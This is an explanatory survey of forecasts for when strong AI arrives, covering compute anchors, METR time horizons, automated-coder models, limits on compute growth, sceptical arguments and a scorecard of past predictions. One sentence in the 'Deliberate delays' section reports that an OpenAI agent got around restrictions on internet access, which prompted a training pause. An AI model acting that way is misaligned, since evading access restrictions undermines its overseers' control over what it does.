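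Fast growth in training compute also makes errors in the anchors hard to detect. If training compute started at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grew by 10.7x a year, it would reach 10^30 in 2027 and 10^40 in 2036 or 2037. Requirements that differ by a factor of ten billion therefore give dates less than ten years apart, so a plausible date is very weak evidence for any particular anchor. Strong AI has not arrived yet, so these dates can be compared only with other forecasts.

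Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The median barely changes if he removes every anchor except the one for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He leaves open whether Cotra's average was close to the truth because the method works or because she was lucky.

He does think experience has ruled out the shortest horizons. By early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, according to tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete. They still fell short of AGI. But METR measures the length of the finished task, while Cotra's horizon is the length of each piece of experience in training. A network trained mostly to predict one token at a time may still be able to complete a task that takes a person several hours. If so, METR's results are some evidence that short-horizon training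 is enough for long tasks, which would favour Cotra's lower anchors. No training run has come close to 10^31 FLOP, so the short-horizon anchor remains untested.

The framework is useful even for people who distrust every anchor. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* compared it to a climate model and recommended that everyone enter their own inputs. Someone who thinks developers will run short of data, for instance, can raise the training requirement and make it fall more slowly. Because the framework can be run with any training requirement, it is not evidence for a particular one.

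An advantage of Crox's replacement for the anchors is that researchers can check it as AI improves, by measuring how much of their work AI can do. At present it depends on the estimate that AI could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks in 2024, which he admitted was hard to base on data. He thought the forecast would change substantially if the true figure were 0.25 or 15 per cent. The forecast also depends on Davidson's guess about how much more computation the remaining tasks will take, and there is least evidence about the hardest of those tasks.

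## Why do some forecasters expect strong AI before 2030, and why do others not?

Forecasters who expect strong AI before 2030 usually extrapolate trends they can measure in existing systems, such as growth in training compute or in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Some sceptics think these trends will slow, while others think they could continue for years without producing strong AI. Few forecasters now rely on brain estimates or biological anchors alone.

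### Planning for the earliest plausible date

Turchin published the first version of his argument about safety planning in 2018. He argued that planners should use the earliest plausible arrival date for AI instead of the median forecast, because there is a 50 per cent chance that AI arrives before the median date. He took 10 petaflops as his hardware threshold and gave Dangerous AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2030.

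Engineers reason similarly when they build a dam to withstand a flood they don't expect to see in their lifetimes. This makes sense if being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early. But people who prepare early may spend years on safeguards for a kind of AI that nobody ends up building. The earliest plausible date also depends on the probability cutoff. A planner who ignores probabilities below 10 per cent will choose a later year than one who ignores only those below 1 per cent.

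Turchin based his estimate on surveys, the growth of neural networks and hardware, hyperbolic growth in history, and the position of observers in time. The surveys are weak evidence about early dates. Someone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within ten years may just be expressing doubt, and forecasts by experts who have all looked at the same trends aren't independent.

One argument extrapolates the yearly growth of neural networks in size and performance to the human level. Its weakness is that nobody knows what size corresponds to that level. Llama 3.1-405B has about 250 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, using a low estimate of 10^14 synapses. Yet it can recall far more facts than any person, while failing at things that most people find easy.

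The hardware argument is the easiest to check. Ten H100 chips, which cost about $300,000, provide 10 petaflops at low precision. Many organisations have therefore passed Turchin's threshold, but that shows only that hardware may be sufficient to run such a system. In a month at full speed, those ten chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

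Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth. A quantity x that grows hyperbolically follows

x = C/(T − t)

where t is the current date, C is a constant, and T is the date when x becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Some writers fit curves like this to population or to major events in history and treat T as the date of a radical change, possibly caused by AI. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Their curve implies about 18 billion people in late 2016, when there were about 7.5 billion. Population growth had slowed since the 1960s, and a good fit to the past had given no warning of it.

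The argument from observers' position assumes that we are at no special point in the history of AI research. In a common version, from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, if a process has lasted *a* years, the probability that it will end within the next *r* years is *r*/(*a* + *r*). Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, the formula in 2021 gave a 12 per cent chance that the search for strong AI would end by 2030. But it would also have given a researcher in 1966 a 50 per cent chance of success by 1976. The result depends on the starting date and on whether we count years or researchers, and it ignores everything known about AI. Neither this argument nor the one from hyperbolic growth adds much support to Turchin's 10 per cent.

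### Legg's forecast of 2028

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has kept to almost the same forecast for more than twenty years. In a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that he had spent the past decade predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. When he then worked out his beliefs more systematically, his most likely year was still 2025, but his average was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. His 90 per cent range was 2018 to 2036.

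Legg started with a graph of the fastest computers of the previous fifty years. He expected them to reach about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even if growth slowed somewhat. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More computing power would help them search for algorithms and would let them use less efficient ones.

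Legg also thought neuroscience was providing useful hints. The brain appeared to use a form of reinforcement learning that computer scientists already knew, but how the cortex worked was much less clear. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models good enough to fill the cortex's role in an AI system.

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg traced his forecast to about 2001, when he read an earlier book by Kurzweil. The book persuaded him that computing power and the world's supply of data would grow exponentially for decades. He expected this growth to make scalable algorithms more valuable and so give people more reason to look for them. Better algorithms would then make data and computing power more valuable and attract more investment. He also calculated that in the 2020s developers could start training models on more data than a person experiences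 in a lifetime, and thought this would eventually lead to human-level AI.

This argument gives a good reason to expect progress in the 2020s, but it does not show how much progress strong AI requires. By 2023 Legg thought training had reached the scale of a human lifetime's data, which he called a first step. The growth of data and computing power does not show whether the remaining steps will take two years or twenty.

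Hanson's old complaint about missing estimates of research effort applies here too. In the comments on Legg's 2009 post, Carl Shulman also asked how Legg could be 90 per cent sure of an 18-year range when other well-informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, but he admitted they were probably a biased sample. When an interviewer later asked for his 10, 50 and 90 per cent dates, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050, which imply a much higher chance of a late arrival than his 2009 range did.

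He is also now forecasting a more specific event. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, or between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. He gave these estimates in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*. Strong AI is probably somewhere between the two, so Legg's 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 implies a slightly lower chance of strong AI by then.

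### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his forecast on the growth of effective compute. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He wrote that this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

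*Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), a talk abstract published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, outlines the argument. In four years, OpenAI's models went from roughly the ability of a preschooler with GPT-2 to that of a smart high-school student with GPT-4. Physical compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude (3.2x) a year, and better algorithms were adding about the same again, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. Aschenbrenner added a further gain from "unhobbling", his term for methods, such as reasoning step by step or using software tools, that let a model make better use of its existing abilities.

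The total comes to about five orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and 2027 (Dubach, 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). Aschenbrenner expected this to produce a second jump in ability as large as the first, which would take AI from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a professional researcher.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that equal steps in computation bring equal steps in ability. The comparison to school years is an analogy, and no test has established that the gap between a preschooler and a high-school student equals the gap between the student and a researcher. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, also thought Aschenbrenner's assumptions needed more scrutiny.

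By contrast, the equation that Ho and colleagues used for a language model's error implies diminishing returns to compute. If both exponents are one third and developers increase model size and training text together, the error falls with the sixth root of training compute. Increasing compute by five orders of magnitude then divides the error by 6.8. An error that starts at 1 falls to 0.15 after the first five orders of magnitude and to 0.02 after the next five, so the second improvement is only about a seventh as large as the first.

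A small reduction in error can still make a big difference. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake spoils it, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete the task 37 per cent of the time, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete it 90 per cent of the time. Aschenbrenner's conclusion could therefore be right even though computation alone does not establish it. To find out, forecasters have to measure what the systems can do.

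### Measuring the length of tasks

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt at this. METR gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to the results, since systems usually succeed more often on tasks that take people less time. In a simple form, the curve is

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s)

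where t is the time a skilled person needs and s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The value h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. It is a measure of difficulty. The system itself may finish much faster or slower than a person.

METR's table of January 2026 lists a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

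Forecasters disagree about how quickly the horizon doubles. It doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are both about 4 months, although the Institute's figure is for the length of task completed 80 per cent of the time. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, these rates give very different dates for when it would reach longer tasks.

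| Doubling time | Tasks of one working month (167 hours) | Tasks of one working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |

The table assumes that each rate stays constant. The fastest is based on only about two years of models, so a few unusually good releases could change it a lot. The 7-month figure, however, depends heavily on years when progress was slower.

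A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for most jobs. In METR's early results, the 80 per cent horizon was about a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, which implies that s is about 0.86. If the same curve applied to a system with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 3 hours and its 99 per cent horizon about 5 minutes. A more reliable system might have a flatter or steeper curve, but an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time will get much less from a system than its 50 per cent horizon suggests. Requiring a higher success rate affects the trend less. If the curve keeps its shape, every horizon doubles at the same rate, and the 80 per cent horizon stays a little over two doublings behind the 50 per cent horizon.

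METR also has too few long tasks. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, so nobody can tell from them whether the fastest trend continued through 2026. Adding tasks is slow and expensive because skilled people have to spend days or weeks on each one.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and a score that a computer can often calculate, while employees have to find out what a client wants, work with colleagues, and notice when a plan no longer makes sense. A system could reach a time horizon of a year on tidy software tasks and still fall short of strong AI. METR's trend is therefore better evidence about when AI will automate programming than about when it will match people across most fields.

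### From time horizons to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first used METR's data in this way. Its model predicts when an AI company will have an automated coder, which the group defines as an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead chose a time horizon they thought an automated coder would need, estimated the effective compute required to reach it, and worked out when a developer would have that much.

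They later decided that this method had serious problems. It isn't clear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the horizon's growth will speed up as effective compute increases, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously. In mid-2026 they added two other ways of estimating the requirement.

They prefer to extrapolate from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

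The evidence on the current uplift is mixed. In a METR study, AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 Anthropic survey, employees' estimates of their uplift averaged 4x, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. This implies uplift minus 1 was doubling every 2 months, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues adjusted the figure to about 3.5 months because the newest model was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

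The table shows how much these inputs change the result, using 20x as the requirement in every row.

| Current uplift | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Months to 20x | Date, counting from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x (Anthropic survey) | 3.5 months | 9 | Spring 2027 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 2x | 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| 1.1x | 5 months | 38 | Autumn 2029 |
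| 1.04x (lowest METR figure) | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |

All five dates fall within about three years of each other, so the forecast depends less on the current uplift than on steady growth. Halstead says that growth might slow if an AI's judgement and trustworthiness improve more slowly than its technical skill, because engineers who have to check everything it does can't work 20 times as fast.

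The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of AI ability. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. All the forecasters give uplift the most weight.

Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs, but he chose them all himself. The group admits that its members may have unconsciously picked values that supported their existing views.

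Halstead, Kokotajlo and Lifland each adjust the model's output. Halstead's version gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and reduced the figures to 60 and 80 per cent, which still leaves his median before 2030. Kokotajlo's central inputs gave a date in early or mid-2028, which he accepted with only a small adjustment. Lifland prefers a later date than the model gives, because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes and good training data may be harder to get than it assumes.

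An automated coder is not yet strong AI. The group has a separate milestone for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than strong AI. It expects that milestone to come after the automated coder, and how much later depends mainly on how much AI can speed up research.

### Could AI speed up its own development?

Davidson's 2023 model already included the feedback from AI doing part of AI research, but there was little to measure at the time. AI companies have since published figures. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had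 an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. More than half of its successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

The share of programming that AI does can make its effect on research look larger than it is. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI does 80 per cent of it instantly, the researcher saves 40 per cent of the total and works 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI did all the programming, the researcher would only be twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and their supply of chips limits how many ideas they can test.

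Each improvement in AI makes researchers faster, but the next improvement is usually harder to find, so the feedback can sustain itself only if the speedup outweighs the added difficulty. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms takes six months and that the next doubling needs twice as much research. If the improved AI makes research 2.5 times as fast, the next doubling will take 4.8 months, and the one after that 3.8 months if the same pattern continues. If it makes research only 1.4 times as fast, the next two doublings will take 8.6 and 12.2 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, but progress accelerates without more people or computing power only in the first.

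Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. AI may therefore already be shortening the time to strong AI, but a forecaster who expects the current pace to continue still has to assume continued growth in money, chips or staff. The AI Futures Project also found that its forecasting model had left out a delay. Researchers usually have to train a new AI model before they benefit from a better algorithm, and training takes time. Including this delay made a very fast acceleration less likely.

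### Is there a closing window?

Training compute cannot keep growing at its current pace indefinitely, and some forecasters treat this as a reason to expect strong AI soon. Aschenbrenner made the argument under the heading "It's this decade or bust", which Rose-Hulman's course slides *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024) reproduce. Companies have increased training compute mainly by spending more. Once they are spending as much as the economy allows, growth in effective compute will slow to roughly the rate at which chips and algorithms improve. If strong AI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, developers are therefore more likely to reach that amount in a year of rapid growth than in a later year.

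For example, suppose strong AI could require anything from today's effective compute to a million times as much, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Suppose also that effective compute grows 12x a year for four years, as Crox estimated, and 2x a year after that. Developers would cover 4.3 of the six orders of magnitude by late 2030. The chance of strong AI by then would be 72 per cent, having risen by 18 percentage points a year, and it would rise by only 5 points a year afterwards.

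The argument depends on the assumed range. If strong AI could require up to a trillion times today's effective compute, the chance by late 2030 falls to 36 per cent. The yearly chance is still much higher before 2030 than after, but strong AI would more likely than not arrive later. If strong AI depends on an idea that computation can't replace, the window matters little. Anyone who accepts the argument should also move their forecast much later if strong AI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s.

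In 2024, Epoch AI examined four limits on the growth of training compute and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, around 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP, central estimate) | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^29 | Electricity that data centres can obtain |
| Chips | 9 × 10^29 | Factory capacity for packaging chips and making fast memory |
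| Data | 2 × 10^30 | Supply of text, images and other training material |
| Latency | 3 × 10^31 | Time each step of training takes, however many chips are available |

The latency limit exists because the network must process each batch of examples and adjust its parameters before it starts the next batch. Developers can divide a batch among more chips, but signals still take time to pass through the network and between the chips. They can also use larger batches and take fewer steps, but beyond a certain batch size the extra examples add little.

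Power is the tightest limit, as a rough calculation shows. A data centre needs about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and other equipment, so one gigawatt supports about 700,000 of them. If each runs at 40 per cent of its maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, together they perform about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in six months. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 44 gigawatts over the same period, or roughly five or six if newer chips and lower precision allowed eight times as much computation per watt.

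In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. That is just under the low end of the 1 to 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI had expected a single site could reach by 2030. If the largest training runs used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2026 and kept growing at the present rate of 4.5x a year, they would reach Epoch AI's central estimate of the limit set by power, 2 × 10^29 FLOP, in the second half of 2029.

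Money may become a limit sooner. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $7 trillion a year, close to a quarter of American GDP. Investors would want very large revenue from AI well before then.

The philosopher Toby Ord draws a different conclusion from the same kind of evidence and expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He has argued that much of the recent improvement in AI came from using more computation for each answer. Developers could increase this cheaply from a low starting level, but each further tenfold increase is expensive. If Ord is right, the rapid growth may end before developers cover most of the range that the closing-window argument assumes.

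Both sides can accept Epoch AI's figures. They disagree about how much more effective compute strong AI requires, and none of the four limits helps to answer that question.

### Multiplying the obstacles

Some sceptics start with the conditions that must all be met for strong AI to arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders at OpenAI. They list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold.

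| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
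| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4 per cent. If they are right, the chance by 2030 must be smaller still.

Critics of this method object that a long enough list of conditions makes almost anything look unlikely. For ten conditions to have a combined probability of 50 per cent, their probabilities must average about 93 per cent, and few people are that confident about uncertain events. When forecasters estimate the later conditions, they may also fail to account fully for the earlier ones having been met. People would have a much stronger reason to build robots and power stations if they already had the algorithms and could run them cheaply. A list of necessary steps can also leave out other routes to the same result.

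Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these objections. They agree that a framework like theirs is almost bound to give low odds, but say they described the steps broadly enough to cover different routes. They also say they raised their estimates for chip and power production to account for the earlier conditions, and lowered others because the prospect of AGI would make war and regulation more likely.

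A bigger problem for their result is the 16 per cent probability they gave to running costs falling far enough. They based this on an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, about 100,000 to a million times Carlsmith's figure of 10^15. They estimated that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, but with Carlsmith's figure that gap would already have closed. Raising the 16 per cent to 90 per cent would increase their overall probability from 0.4 to about 2.2 per cent.

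Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's target is also much harder to reach than strong AI. A system that could do a capable person's cognitive work would count as strong AI even if it were expensive, had no robot body and ran in only one data centre. Their first two conditions are the most relevant to strong AI, and their estimates give a 24 per cent chance of meeting both. Allowing for all five ways that progress could go wrong reduces this to about 9 per cent. They are therefore sceptical about strong AI as well, but much less so than the headline figure of 0.4 per cent suggests.

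### Are language models the wrong route?

Yann LeCun, who helped develop deep learning and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, however much computation they get. He argues that text leaves out most of what a child learns from watching the world and handling objects. A system that learns mainly to predict words therefore lacks, he thinks, the good model of the world it needs to plan its actions and foresee their effects.

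LeCun's argument contradicts Legg's reasoning more directly than a low estimate of future computing power would. Legg expected important advances once models could train on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. If LeCun is right, the kind of data matters more than the amount, and a model could train on thousands of lifetimes' worth of text without learning what a toddler knows about objects.

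The rapid growth of time horizons is evidence against the strongest version of LeCun's view. Developers also no longer rely on text prediction alone; they train models on images and reward them for completing tasks. LeCun could still be right that these systems will hit a limit, since programming is unusually well suited to them. Programmers leave a detailed written record of their work, and a computer can check whether a program runs.

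Other sceptics point to how many examples AI needs to learn something new. Some would not call a system AGI unless it could learn from as few examples as a person. By that standard, a system could do most office work and still not qualify, so part of this dispute is about which event to forecast.

### Deliberate delays

Companies or governments may choose to delay strong AI even if it is technically possible before 2030. The AI Futures Project now states that its dates apply only if development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. Previously, some of its forecasters assumed there would be no deliberate slowdown, although its published explanation implied that they had allowed for one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates imply a 37 per cent chance that regulation or a delay caused by AI itself would prevent AGI, as they define it, from arriving by 2043.

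In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. How much a pause delays strong AI depends on what else stops. If companies keep buying chips and improving their algorithms during the pause, they can start again with a larger training run and make up some of the lost time. If investors leave or a law also limits data centre construction, the delay could last longer than the pause.

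## How have the dated forecasts fared?

It is too early to score most forecasts of strong AI before 2030. But the deadlines of some early forecasts have passed, and several forecasters who gave later dates also made shorter-term claims.

Turchin cites one of the boldest early forecasts, by a writer named Shakirov, who in 2016 expected AGI between 2021 and 2026. The most detailed recent claims are in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the first unreliable AI agents to superintelligence by the end of 2027.

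The verdicts below are as of late November 2026. A claim is too vague to score if people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether it came true.

| Forecaster | Year made | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1998 | There is a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033 | Still open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 | Still open for a long, strict test |
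| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI, most likely in 2025, with an average date of 2028 | Still open |
| Legg | 2011 | An impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years | Missed by about three years |
| Shakirov | 2016 | AGI between 2021 and 2026 | Missed, unless a current system counts |
| Shakirov | 2017 | A 70 per cent chance of AGI before 2027 | Missed, unless a current system counts |
| Turchin | 2018 | Earliest plausible dates of 2021 to 2022 | Missed, as he admitted in 2021 |
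| Turchin | 2021 | A 10 per cent chance of Dangerous AI before 2030 | Still open |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | AI will master GPQA within a generation or two of models | Met |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Models will outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Too vague to score |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Missed for any single AI developer |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Open-source models will fade | Missed |
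| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Still open |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | A US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Still open |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Missed, at 74.5 per cent |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company by the end of 2025 | Met, at about $20 billion |
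| *AI 2027* | 2025 | China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | Missed |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence, during 2027 | Still open |

### The early dates

Shakirov based his forecast partly on image recognition. He found that the lowest error on the ImageNet test fell from 25 per cent in 2011 to 3.8 per cent in 2015. He described this as halving every year, but his figures imply a halving about every 18 months. When Turchin checked the trend in 2021, he thought it had generally continued until a recent slowdown. But in his figures the error fell from 7.8 per cent in 2015 to 1.2 per cent in 2020, a halving every 22 months. Programs had beaten human accuracy on ImageNet by then, but AGI had not arrived.

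In the same update, Turchin admitted that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, were clearly wrong. But GPT-3 had convinced him that powerful general-purpose AI was possible, so he did not become more cautious, and he moved the earliest plausible date for Dangerous AI to around 2025. That year has also passed, though he had not offered it as a prediction.

The Brier score, a common way to grade probability forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Turchin's 10 per cent will score 0.01 if Dangerous AI has not arrived by 2030 and 0.81 if it has. Legg's 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 will score 0.25 either way, which shows why a single event is a poor test of a probabilistic forecaster.

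Legg made an easier forecast to check in December 2011, when he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a system with learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language that could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had separate programs with rudimentary versions of these abilities, but no single system with all of them. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, with one network that could chat, describe pictures, play video games and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

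Whether Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has already come true depends on the version of the Turing test used. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's public bet on the 2029 date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor has much stricter rules, including two-hour interviews.

### Aschenbrenner's intermediate claims

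Aschenbrenner's most successful predictions were about tests and computation. In "From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he noted that the best model scored about 60 per cent on the GPQA science questions, compared with about 80 per cent for people with doctorates in the field. He expected AI to master the test within a generation or two. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 88 per cent.

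He expected effective compute to grow 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, which he counted through the end of 2027. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so that period is closer to five years. At the observed rate of 10.7x a year, effective compute would grow nearly 90,000-fold over the full period, compared with only 13,000-fold over four years.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post written with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, rates three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions as on track. One is that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. The evidence includes GPT-5.4's score of about 83 per cent on GDPval, a test of knowledge-work tasks. But graduates also have to decide which tasks are worth doing and deal with the consequences, so people could accept that score and still disagree about whether the prediction came true.

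Aschenbrenner was too optimistic about revenue. He forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026, which *How did Leo do?* (Harris, 2026) compared with a best figure of $60 billion that March. Reuters later reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic and OpenAI together had passed $100 billion by August, so if the forecast covers the industry, it was wrong by months rather than years.

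*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* says Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was to expect that open-source models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret algorithms. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones and much cheaper. One reader objected that investors were still putting enormous sums into the leading companies, which suggests they expect the lead to be valuable. The author replied that a lead of a few months can be valuable to a company without denying the technology to a rival country. Aschenbrenner's argument for treating models as state secrets depends on denying rival countries the technology.

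### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

The AI Futures Project graded its scenario in February 2026 by estimating, for each measurable prediction, how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. For example, if a company takes six months to reach a valuation that it reaches in three months in the scenario, the pace is 50 per cent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall pace of about 65 per cent. The last row of the table comes from an update that the project published in August.

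| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its US rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |

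The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, may have been better than the result suggests. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the whole set, so the forecast score of 85 per cent was close to the most a model could achieve without having seen the answers.

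The scenario also scored low on AI's effect on the speed of AI research. AI Futures Project (2026) explains that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published its study of how little AI helped experienced programmers. AI did become more useful during 2025, but the forecasters later concluded that by the end of the year it had sped up research only about as much as they had first assumed for the beginning.

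Time horizons grew about as fast as forecast or about a third slower, depending on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80 per cent horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in their published graph, which contained an error.

The overall figure rose to about 75 per cent in August. AI Futures Project uses that as its working figure but gives a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures it includes and how it averages them. Some of the increase reflects real events. One grader wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that valuation had gone from 44 per cent of the predicted pace to roughly on trend, and that revenue was further ahead than before.

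The group also changed its method. It dropped its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench Verified, and for computation in late 2025. It began to estimate separately how much AI speeds up research inside the leading companies and how much publicly available AI does. The group did not say how much of the rise from 65 to 75 per cent came from these changes.

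The February figure depended on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computation, where progress was mostly on schedule. To keep computation from dominating, the group averaged the results within each category first and got 58 to 66 per cent. A simple average of the individual predictions gave 75 per cent, and their median was 84 per cent. The choice of average affected the figure as much as six months of new evidence did, so the change from 65 to 75 per cent does not show that progress accelerated.

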